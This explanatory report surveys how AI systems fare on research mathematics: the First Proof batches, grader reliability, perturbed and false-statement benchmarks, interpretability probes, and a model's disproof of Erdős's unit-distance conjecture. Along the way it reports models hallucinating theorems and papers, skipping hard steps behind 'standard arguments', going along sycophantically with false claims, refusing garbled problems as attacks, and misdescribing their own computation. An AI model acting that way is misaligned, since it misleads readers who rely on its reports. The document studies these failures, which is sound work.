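The two scores measure slightly different things, because people helped the models in different ways. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful, so some of the credit belongs to them. They also asked it to expand some steps after experts had commented, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. Feng and colleagues pasted in the questions and did not intervene while Aletheia worked, though they ran two versions of it and used their own expertise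 to choose a preferred answer.

The notes on the public models describe several kinds of failure. Lauren Williams had asked for a random process that settles into a given distribution and whose rules do not use the formula for that distribution. The models' best answer was a standard method that works for any distribution because it takes the formula as an input, which is the trivial solution she had tried to exclude. On another question, the models cited invented lemmas and, in one run, an invented paper.

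Tamara Kolda, by contrast, thought the best answer to her question was better than her own. It needed less computation because it used an idea that seemed obvious to her only afterwards. She then searched for the idea and found it in an existing paper, which the model had not cited.

### The second batch

The organizers of First Proof found some solutions in the first batch nearly impossible to vet and could not always tell how much mathematicians had steered the models, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every test themselves, as described in *First Proof Second Batch*. Nature described the second batch as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

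Mathematicians in ten fields contributed problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, and recorded in advance what was new in each proof and how hard it had been to find. The organizers first tested several public models on the candidate problems, with a limit of 30 minutes. They dropped two problems that followed quickly from the literature, and the models solved none of the remaining ten. The batch is therefore probably somewhat harder than an ordinary sample of research lemmas.

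Four systems took part. Each had 24 hours, one attempt and no human help, and could use only publicly available models. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single fixed prompt. The others were harnesses, programs that call models many times and have them check and revise drafts. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and Moonshot, from the University of California, Los Angeles, relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Momus, from Princeton, used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

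Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to referee the proofs. The organizers labeled each proof with a random animal name to hide its origin and gave it to two or three referees. Correctness counted most, but the referees also assessed novelty, exposition and citations. They could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without further review. Proofs in the top two grades passed.

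| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Total cost | Cost per passing proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. ProofCouncil has only nine results because errors on OpenAI's servers stopped its work on problem 6. ChatGPT and Moonshot both solved that problem, so ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved seven. Momus's developers reported faults that corrupted parts of its run. Running ChatGPT cost $8 to $16 a problem, and running the harnesses cost $36 to $951. *ProofCouncil* (2026) puts its system's average at about $350 a problem, roughly 30 times the price of asking ChatGPT once.

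ProofCouncil's most impressive proof was for problem 5, which concerns a randomly moving curve pinned at both ends, something like a vibrating string. Noise shakes the curve, a smoothing force evens it out, and wherever its height is exactly zero it gets an upward push. The problem is to determine whether more than one probability distribution over the curve's shapes can stay unchanged under this motion. The push acts at a single height, which makes it too irregular for the classical methods. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to show that there is at most one such distribution.

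ProofCouncil instead bounded the total effect of the push with the stochastic sewing lemma, which controls irregular random quantities by cutting time into short pieces. Given that bound, the push is only a small disturbance of a simpler equation whose long-run behavior is well understood, and a classical argument finishes the proof. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, though they wanted the purpose of its first lemma explained before the lemma was proved. The editors noted that it established a stronger intermediate result than the human proof did.

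ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed on the same problem when it worked alone. It treated a result that holds only almost everywhere as if it held everywhere, which concealed the central difficulty. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the mistake.

No system made substantial progress on problem 4, from Larry Guth. The task was to prove that a certain kind of map from one four-dimensional box onto another, which must not stretch areas, can exist only if the side lengths satisfy one of two inequalities. ChatGPT cited one of Guth's earlier papers for a theorem that the paper does not contain and that was essentially the statement to be proved. In one referee's words, the submission "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated". Momus began with two inequalities that fail a simple check, because when both boxes grow by a factor c, one side of each inequality grows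 as c⁴ and the other as c⁵. ProofCouncil spent $951, got partway and made clear that it had not proved the result.

Referees often saw a milder version of ChatGPT's mistake. The systems worked through routine steps in great detail, then skipped the hardest one, appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a source that did not support it. A reader who checks only a few steps of such a proof will probably pick sound ones.

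The time people had needed for a problem was a poor predictor of whether a system would solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on the work behind problem 6, which ChatGPT solved for $11. No system solved problem 8, although its contributors thought an advanced graduate student in the area could.

### The third batch

In October 2026, each of ten new problems with known proofs of up to 12 pages was correctly solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven for $36. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a harness called MerLean solved four and Anthropic's Siege solved three. Humanize, which runs on the downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none.

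Referees now scored each proof from −1 to 1, and a proof counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. Because scores could be negative, submitting nothing could be better than submitting a wrong proof. Siege withheld five answers, but only three of the five it submitted were correct. GPT-6 Astra answered every problem and got a higher proportion right. On these problems, Siege did not reliably withhold its wrong proofs.

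A harness does not always improve the model inside it. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as one of the two base models in the MerLean harness, but MerLean solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone.

### Guidance on problems that someone else has set

These results are good evidence that current systems have intuition as guidance. The systems could not look up the proofs, and a blind search for an argument several pages long would fail however much computation it used. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also needed surprisingly little text. Half of its proofs in the second batch passed, and its billed output, including its working, averaged about 47,000 tokens a problem, the length of a short book.

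GPT-6 Astra then solved more problems at less than a third of the cost. This fits the expectation that better guidance should produce more proofs from less computation, but ten problems is a small sample, the two sets differed, and price is only a rough measure of computation. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, also points out that a product like ChatGPT 5.5 Pro combines several models, so one query may involve more checking and retrying than a user can see.

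Four problems in the second batch also tested judgments of plausibility, because they asked whether a statement was true. The editors describe only two of the 16 answers, both from Momus, as attempts to prove the wrong side. Only eight of the 16 passed, so the systems often chose the right side without being able to prove it. Luck could explain some of these correct choices, since each question had two possible answers.

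It is less clear how much of the guidance came from the literature. Problem 2 is a variant of a theorem about how short a paper Möbius band (a strip joined into a loop with a half twist) can be, which Richard Schwartz published in 2025 after about four years of intermittent work. Schwartz changed the setting so that a system could not just quote his theorem, but would have to find its own proof or see that his paper was relevant and translate the argument. Three systems translated it, and two of them kept his letter labels without citing him. They did have to see that his method applied, but Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew his paper to do the same fairly quickly.

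Problem 3 required a less obvious connection. It asks for which probabilities p a certain weighted sum of random zeros and ones reaches its average value with probability at least p. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, considered their main contribution to be noticing a link to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old and concerns sums of numbers. ProofCouncil derived a condition that is a special case of that conjecture, apart from a trivial rescaling, but did not recognize it, and so missed the kind of deep analogy that Poincaré described. It still proved the inequality for a new family of values, and the referees passed it. With the link, it could have used a published theorem to cover every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

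Models can also make up for a lack of judgment with stamina, as Gowers suggested. Howlett reports that one system solved a problem using a strategy the contributors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

The models had one advantage in First Proof, which was that a person had already found a fairly short proof for each problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom removed that advantage by giving five models 68 open problems of Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. They required the solutions in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other models solved none. The two success rates are not directly comparable, because some of the Erdős problems may have no short solution and the Lean requirement adds work. The gap is still a reason not to treat First Proof's seven out of ten as a success rate for research in general.

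These tests do not cover choosing problems or building theories. Abouzaid and colleagues stress that they examine only the last and best-specified stage of research, after somebody has found the question and the concepts needed to state it. Their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which depended on Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and on Richard Hamilton's account of how such objects change. By June the organizers still had no concrete proposal for testing whether a system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. A referee also cannot tell from a finished proof whether the system that wrote it experienced anything.

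### Qualities beyond correctness

A reader can learn very little from a correct proof. One referee said that ChatGPT's proof for problem 6 followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". In the third batch, referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition, though nine of the ten were correct.

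Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, tried to measure such qualities automatically. They had models write full solutions to 382 high-school-level competition problems, then compared two models on a problem only if both had solved it correctly. A rating system used these comparisons to rank the models on each of five measures.

| Measure | How Petrov and colleagues assess it |
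|---|---|
| Conciseness | A model shortens the proof as far as it can without changing the logic, and they divide the original word count by the new one |
| Computational ease | A judging model picks the proof that relies less on calculation and checking of cases |
| Cognitive simplicity | A judging model picks the proof whose argument is easier to follow |
| Diversity | They sample four solutions from the same model and measure how widely the techniques vary |
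| Adaptivity | They ask for a particular technique and check that the proof is correct and really uses it |

Diversity is measured as the entropy H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of a model's correct solutions that use technique j. If four correct solutions all use the same technique, H is 0. With natural logarithms, H is about 0.69 if they split evenly between two techniques and about 1.39 if each uses a different one.

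DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proofs were the most concise and used the least calculation, while GPT-5.6 Sol was best at following a requested technique. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. Most of the measures correlated only weakly with accuracy, so a model that solves more problems doesn't necessarily write better proofs. Prompts could shift conciseness, computational ease and cognitive simplicity, but this often moderately reduced accuracy.

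Petrov and colleagues present these measures as proxies, and adaptivity is the only one for which a change in one direction is always an improvement. An expert may want the shortest version of an argument, while a student needs the steps an expert would skip. Cognitive simplicity comes closest to what Thurston wanted from proofs, but easy steps do not guarantee understanding. The scores come from models judging school-level problems, so they may not carry over to research papers.

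### How far to trust an accepted proof

Every score above depends on graders, and expert graders make mistakes. OpenAI first believed that its model had probably solved question 2 of the first batch, then changed its assessment after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Experts also disagree about how much detail a publishable proof needs. Of the seven whom Feng and colleagues consulted about Aletheia's proof for question 8, five accepted it and two considered it incomplete, though none identified an error. Problem setters make mistakes too. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that a human review of FrontierMath, a widely used set of difficult problems, found errors in 42% of them.

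Aletheia's results give a rough idea of how well a model can check proofs. Its two versions submitted 12 solutions that had passed the system's own checks. The experts accepted nine, including the disputed one. Of the other three, one was based on a misreading of the question, one was inadequate, and one contained a critical flaw.

The flawed proof involved the Euler characteristic, a number computed for a finite shape by counting its pieces with alternating signs. If a symmetry swaps the pieces in pairs, the total has to be even. Aletheia applied this fact to a space that might not meet the necessary finiteness condition, and the fact can fail for infinite spaces. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that a checking agent based on GPT-5.4, given the same proof, had difficulty refuting the false step because counterexamples were scarce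 online. The agent also tended to reject the proof for a bad reason, objecting to an assumption that specialists accept by convention. To test whether the agent could find the real error, the researchers cut the proof down to its first argument and stated the assumption explicitly.

Even a fairly accurate grader can accept many wrong proofs if most submissions are wrong. Suppose that 20 of every 100 submitted proofs are right, and that a grader rejects 10% of the right proofs and accepts 10% of the wrong ones. The grader then accepts 18 right proofs and 8 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted proofs are right.

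If a second grader with the same error rate independently reads the proofs the first one accepted, it accepts 16.2 right proofs and 0.8 wrong ones on average, so a proof that both accept is right 95% of the time. Together, the two graders reject 19% of the right proofs. But graders tend to miss the same things. If the second grader repeats the first one's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, a proof that both accept is right only 80% of the time.

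| Share of submitted proofs that are right | Accepted by one grader | Accepted by two graders, half of verdicts copied | Accepted by two independent graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% right | 45% right | 81% right |
| 20% | 69% right | 80% right | 95% right |
| 50% | 90% right | 94% right | 99% right |

Human referees are not fully independent either. Those at Harvard made their own judgments but could ask one another to clarify points of mathematics. Models are probably less independent, because they train on much the same text and a harness often has one model check its own work. Petrov and colleagues cite earlier research in which models came close to people at judging whether a proof was correct, but may have done worse on their own solutions. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which uses model graders on 82 open questions, warns that agreement among graders does not show how often they are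 wrong. It proposes that experts regrade a sample, including cases on which all the models agreed, without knowing the models' verdicts.

Apparent agreement among models can even result from a software fault. *Viva La Vida* (2026) documents a run in which a panel of three models seemed to reject a proof unanimously. Two had found real flaws, but the third had returned an error message, which the program recorded as a rejection.

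A checker's mistakes matter more when a system makes repeated attempts. Suppose a system cannot prove a statement but keeps generating proofs until its checker accepts one, and the checker wrongly accepts 10% of bad proofs. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 bad proofs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Extra attempts can therefore help a system find a correct proof, but they also make it more likely to find a wrong one that its checker accepts. Proof assistants largely avoid this problem because their kernels almost never accept an invalid proof.

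## Altered problems and measurements inside the network

The First Proof results leave open how much the models reasoned and how much they recalled methods from the literature. One way to tell is to alter a problem and test whether a model that could solve the original can solve the new version. Another is to measure the activity inside the network while the model works.

### New numbers and broken methods

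The best-known early test, GSM-Symbolic (2024), turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates so researchers could vary the names and numbers without changing the reasoning. Adding one clause to a problem cut accuracy by up to 65%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). In October 2025, every model tested in *MathRobust-LV* (2025) still did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems. By August 2026, stronger models mostly handled new wording and formats but did badly on questions with impossible premises.

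*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) distorted the text of problems from the AIME, an American contest for school students, in 13 ways. Most closed frontier models held up, but open-weight models did much worse. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% of its accuracy on average, mainly because it refused to answer, apparently mistaking the garbled text for an attack. The score alone would not distinguish these refusals from failures of reasoning.

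New numbers mostly test whether a model has memorized an answer. To find out whether models memorize methods, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, had 12 PhD students rewrite 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. They rewrote each problem twice with as few edits as possible. The original method still works on the simple version and fails on the hard version. Both versions have new answers, so a memorized answer is always wrong. Here is one problem with its hard version:

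| | Original | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them are picked at random to speak | The same, but the three speak in a fixed order |
| Question | How likely is it that the three sit side by side? | How likely is it that the second speaker sits next to both the first and the third? |
| Answer | 1/12 | 1/36 |

In the original problem, 10 of the 120 possible trios, or 1/12, sit side by side. In the hard version, the second speaker must also sit in the middle, which happens in a third of the possible orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in half of 20 trials. In 30% of its failures, its solution required the three speakers to sit together but left out the order, giving 1/12.

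MATH has a training part, which developers openly train on, and a test part. Comparing a model's scores on the two parts shows how much its success depends on having seen the problems.

| Model | Original, training part | Original, test part | Simple version, training part | Simple version, test part | Hard version, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32% | 5% | 7% | 8% | 6% |
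| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 67% | 57% | 60% | 39% |
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 93% | 97% | 78% |

MetaMath-13B, an older open model, did six times as well on problems from the training part, but this advantage vanished when the numbers changed, because it had memorized particular problems. o1-mini did not have this advantage, so memorized answers cannot explain its score, but it still lost 16 points when the method stopped working. Huang and colleagues read 20 of its errors and attributed about 40% of them, only eight errors, to memorized techniques applied where they no longer fit. The hard versions were also meant to be harder, so some of the drop has nothing to do with memory.

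Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried to change the setting of a problem while keeping its plan of solution. They used all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. One 1938 problem is to find the shape of a buoy, made of a cylinder and two cones, that holds the most for a given surface area. Some versions change only the symbols, sometimes misleadingly, so that the volume V might be called "surfacearea". Another changes the setting by making one cone shorter, but the solver still has to write down area and volume, eliminate a variable, differentiate and check the endpoints.

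Across 18 models, accuracy fell by a median of about 2 percentage points after renaming and 10 after a change of setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78% to 64% when the setting changed, and the gap between the two drops was no smaller for the strongest models. Of the problems it had solved in their original form, the median model missed 40% after renaming and 70% after a change of setting. Total accuracy hardly changed after renaming, so models must also have solved many renamed problems that they had missed before. This suggests that much of the 40% loss came from chance variation between attempts.

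Hao and colleagues then gave models the opening of an expert's solution, up to the first equation. This helped models solve a significant number of the renamed problems they had failed, but made no significant difference when the setting had changed. They conclude that models have trouble applying a plan in a new setting. Harder calculation, which a good opening doesn't make easier, could be part of the reason. The best ratio of height to radius is 2√5/5 for the original buoy, but for the altered buoy it is the root of a cubic equation with no simple solution.

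These results bear on intuition as guidance, particularly analogy as Poincaré described it. The models usually notice that a problem resembles a familiar one, but they are worse at noticing how it differs and adjusting the method. People make this mistake too. In Abraham Luchins's 1942 water-jar experiments, people who had practiced one method kept using it on problems with a much easier solution. Hao and colleagues tested only models, so their results can't show whether models are more prone to this mistake than mathematics students. But Claude's 50% success rate on the round-table problem looks more like carelessness than inability.

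### Unfamiliar definitions

Research often needs definitions that no library contains, but programs that write Lean proofs train mostly on Mathlib. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these programs depend on Mathlib, using 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I*, which builds numbers, limits and other basic objects from scratch. The programs received each exercise in two versions, one with Tao's definitions included and one translated into Mathlib's terms. Human experts corrected 33 of the translations.

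With 128 attempts per exercise, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 73% of the Mathlib versions and 49% of Tao's. Over the five provers and settings tested, the average drop was 26 percentage points. General-purpose models with eight attempts each also did worse on Tao's versions. GPT-5.1 went from 65% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro from 61% to 46%. The size of the drop depended on how many new definitions an exercise needed:

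| New definitions needed | Tao's version solved | Mathlib version solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 68% |
| Ten or more | 6% | 53% |

One exercise is backwards induction, which states that if P(m + 1) always implies P(m), and P(n) is true, then P(m) is true for every m up to n. The Mathlib version and Tao's version look almost identical in Lean, but Goedel-Prover proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none.

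Taylor and colleagues attribute the gap to the unfamiliar framework, not to harder mathematics, but Tao's version also requires more work. In Mathlib a prover can cite ready-made facts about addition and order, whereas in Tao's version it has to prove many of them first. A student who knew the subject well would also need longer. The provers' skill seems to consist partly of knowing what is in Mathlib, which is useful but different from being able to reason from any given definition. In one case a prover did better with Tao's version. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved a squeeze theorem for limits twice in 128 attempts from Tao's explicit definition, and never from Mathlib's more abstract one.

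Some developers now use this dependence on familiar material. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a theorem in equivalent ways, ranks the versions by how well the prover predicts their text, and tries the seven most predictable along with the original. Mathematicians also restate problems in more convenient terms, but not because the wording is more common.

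A failed Lean proof is also weak evidence that a model had no idea how to approach the problem. *MathAdv* (2026) reports that many failed formal proofs begin with a reasonable mathematical idea and break down because a step is missing or the model cites a lemma that does not exist.

### False statements presented as theorems

An examiner can test a model's understanding by asking it to prove something false. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) does this with 501 problems from 2025 competitions. GPT-5-mini used the official solutions to write false but plausible versions, and a former IMO medalist reviewed them. One original problem concerns functions f from the integers greater than or equal to 10¹⁰⁰ to the integers that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y) for a fixed positive integer c. Only the zero function satisfies this equation, but in the false version the model must show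 that a nonzero one does too.

GPT-5 did best, but it still offered a proof of the false statement 28.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time. The more revealing figure comes from the problems that required a proof. When GPT-5 had failed to prove the true version, it "proved" the false one 47% of the time. When it had succeeded, it did so 21% of the time. A person who understood the theorem would hardly ever do that. (A small model decided which of the original proofs were correct, so some of the 21% may come from proofs that were never sound.)

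The failure could also come from deference to the user. When Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement, it tried to in 97.7% of cases. They take this as evidence of sycophancy, a tendency to go along with whatever the user believes. The result shows that the prompt determined which side the model argued for, but not that the model could tell which side was right, because an attempt is not a successful disproof. Telling models to check the statement first helped, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34 points. At least some of the false proofs, then, came from following instructions too readily rather than from an inability to see the flaw.

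The best models have since improved a great deal. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a monthly test built from claims that recent research papers have refuted. One item asks for a proof that, in some noncommutative finite group with an odd number of elements, two random elements commute with probability exactly 1/17. GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in its 168 responses to the August problems. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said that it could not prove it in the other 91.

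A model can learn from training to admit when its own work has failed, without any understanding of the statement. To identify a false research claim, it has to judge the mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra did this 46% of the time. That is good evidence of guidance, which includes a sense of what is plausible, and some evidence of understanding.

Other current models are less reliable. A response earns three points for calling the statement false, two for admitting failure or openly changing the statement, one for changing it silently and none for claiming a proof. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78%, but Gemini 4 Argon scored only 40%, below the 67% a model would get by always admitting failure.

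The monthly schedule also helps check for training-data overlap. If models did well because they had read the source papers, their scores should fall on papers published after their release. Dekoninck and colleagues found almost no such difference on their tests. Current models are therefore unlikely to have scored well by memorizing the papers, although they may still have learned the methods from older ones.

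### Reading and changing a network's activity

Altered problems show when a model fails but give only indirect evidence of how it works. Researchers who have access to the network can look more directly. For each token, each layer of the network produces a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some property from this list. The simplest kind computes

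p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w a list of weights, b a constant and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit w and b on examples for which they know the answer, then test the probe on new ones.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also change the hidden state in a chosen way and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

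Researchers have traced addition more fully than any other piece of mathematics inside language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) follows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit exactly. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. Yet when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

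Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a geometric version of exact addition in three mid-sized models. These models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape that combines a position along a line with positions on circles. On a circle with ten places, the number a sits at an angle of 36a degrees, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 6 and 8, the angles are 216 and 288 degrees, which add up to 504. That is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the angle for 4, which is the last digit of 14. Since 4 and 14 share the same angle on this circle, a model needs other parts of the helix to represent a number's size.

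The interpretability company Goodfire shows a model using circles with 2, 5 and 10 places in parallel to add 6 and 8 in this way while working out a month. Goodfire then shifted the model's activity along these circles to test whether they affect the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise found strong evidence that the helix has a causal role in addition and subtraction.

These findings count against the view that a model trained to predict text can learn only regularities of wording. Nobody programmed the circles, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call their result striking evidence that models trained on general text learn complex mathematical algorithms on their own. A network can therefore complete a pattern by calculating. The findings are much weaker evidence about guidance, because adding two numbers involves no choice of route. The mismatch between Claude's calculation and its explanation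 is relevant to intuition as experience. Claude gave a standard textbook account of its own working, and that account was wrong, which is a reason for caution when a model describes a flash of insight.

### Signals of a right answer

Guiding an attempt requires some sense of how it is going. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this sense inside open models that write out their reasoning at length. They split the reasoning at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", had another model mark the intermediate answer in each piece as right or wrong, and trained a probe to predict these marks from the hidden state at the end of each piece.

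The probe's score measures how well it ranks answers. A score of 1 means that it rates every right answer higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The probe scored 0.84 on MATH problems for an 8-billion-parameter model and over 0.9 on AIME problems for a larger one. A simple weighted sum was often enough. The same method worked much worse on a related model that had not been trained to produce long working, which suggests that this training strengthens the signal.

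Part of the signal is present before the model reaches an answer. The probe's accuracy was 79% at its best, and only about 14 points lower when it read the hidden state a tenth of the way through a piece. Accuracy rose steeply over that first tenth, changed little through the middle and rose noticeably again just before the answer. Accuracy overstates how well such a probe works when most answers are right, as they usually were here, but a probe that rated every answer as right would not improve as the answer came closer.

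The models do not make full use of this information. Zhang and colleagues stopped the models' reasoning as soon as the probe was confident enough, and saved up to 24% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. Without this intervention, the models often kept checking answers that their hidden states already indicated were correct. The signal is also narrow, since a probe trained on grade-school mathematics scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

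A later study, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), compared a probe with a program that used only features of the written text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked. The probe scored 0.81 and the program 0.77 or 0.78, depending on the size of the model. Most of what the probe picks up is therefore also visible in the written working.

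Subhnil and colleagues also looked for the step at which an attempt goes wrong. From each point t in the working, they had the model continue several times and estimated the value V(t) as the share of continuations that ended with a correct answer. The fatal step is the first one from which V stays at or below 0.1. A mathematician judges this value when deciding whether an unfinished argument is worth pursuing, so a probe that could read it would be strong evidence of guidance.

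The probes did badly at this. In the larger model, a probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right favorably rated 81% of the wrong attempts that a single step had ruined. No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that guessed a late step based only on the length of the working. One probe tended to rate attempts ruined by a single step above those that had stayed recoverable to the end, while another, trained differently on the same hidden states, tended to do the reverse. A probe's ratings can therefore reflect its training as much as the model's evaluation of an attempt. The models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the signal may be clearer in larger ones.

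### From arithmetic to proofs

Proof, unlike arithmetic, requires the model to work out what follows from what. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) examined this in networks trained on small logic problems, which give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement follows. A person can solve them by forward chaining: applying the rules to the known facts, adding whatever follows, and repeating. A probe could identify from the hidden states which intermediate statements were provable, and was more accurate in networks with more layers. This is what one would expect if the networks do something like forward chaining internally, without writing the steps down.

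These problems were much simpler than a research proof. They needed at most about six steps, and their rules were all stated in advance. A proof like the one ProofCouncil found for the random curve depends on choosing a tool that is not mentioned in the problem, and none of these studies measured a network while it made such a choice. A system that writes out pages of working may also do much of its reasoning in the text, where a probe of one hidden state would miss it.

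The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition organized by Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, gives entrants an olympiad-level problem and a model that solved it. Entrants must predict from the model's behavior and internal activity whether it will also solve altered versions of the problem. Guessing would be right half the time. In the organizers' own trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of the hidden state at the end of the question was right 58% of the time, and a method that tracked the model's confidence throughout its working was right 69% of the time. The margins of error are wide, about 7 points for the probe and 10 for the confidence method, so the probe may be little better than guessing, and tracking confidence is the more promising approach.

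## Case reports of open problems solved by models

None of the probing studies measured a network while it chose the tool for a research proof, so the closest evidence about such choices comes from open problems that models have solved and experts have studied in detail. Experts can often tell which ideas in a solution are new and which come from the literature, and sometimes the model's written working is also available.

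### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because nearly every point has one neighbor to its right and one above it. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. In a grid with spacing 1, a step of 4 across and 33 up has length √1105, and so do steps of 9 and 32, 12 and 31, and 23 and 24. Counting all directions, 32 steps have this length. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1105 gives them all length 1, so a large grid has about 16n pairs.

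The number 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and each of these primes is one more than a multiple of 4. Multiplying by another prime of this kind doubles the number of steps but also makes them longer, so the grid must be much larger for most steps to stay inside it. The best balance gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the extra term in the exponent does the same for every arrangement. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is much higher, about n^(4/3).

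On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had refuted the conjecture. The model proved that for some fixed δ above zero, there are arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances. Its proof did not give a value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that 0.014 works.

The construction starts by treating the points of Erdős's grid as Gaussian integers, numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Dividing 2 + i by its mirror image 2 − i gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1, so adding it to a point moves the point by one unit. Other primes give other steps of length 1, and multiplying these numbers together gives more. Erdős kept to the Gaussian integers and used more and more primes.

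The model instead fixed the primes and changed the number system, using an infinite sequence of systems of increasing degree. In a system of degree 2f, each number has f complex coordinates instead of one. In the systems the proof uses, a number with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them, so adding it moves a point by a distance of exactly 1 in every coordinate. The proof takes the points in a bounded region and keeps only one coordinate of each, which places them in the plane. No two points land in the same place, and points that differed by a number of length 1 are still a distance of 1 apart.

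Higher degree helps because a suitable prime splits into more factors. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, gives a simplified proof in which the prime 101 splits into f mirror-image pairs. Each pair offers a separate choice, so the number of unit steps grows exponentially with f. If there are at most A^f points and at least B^f unit distances, with B larger than A, then n points have at least n^(log B / log A) unit distances, and the exponent does not depend on f. For example, A = 100 and B = 200 would give an exponent of about 1.15. The exponent in the simplified proof exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

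More complicated number systems could cancel this gain, because their numbers can be spread more thinly and may not factor uniquely. Golod–Shafarevich theory, a well-known part of algebraic number theory, provides an infinite sequence of systems in which these effects stay small enough.

### What was new in the proof

Most experts seem to have believed the conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, thinks people mostly tried to prove it. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

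Sawin explains in the companion paper that the natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one other number system and use more and more primes. This gives the same growth whichever system one picks, so someone looking for a counterexample would have had little reason to try a sequence of systems.

| Approach | Number system | Primes | Unit distances |
|---|---|---|---|
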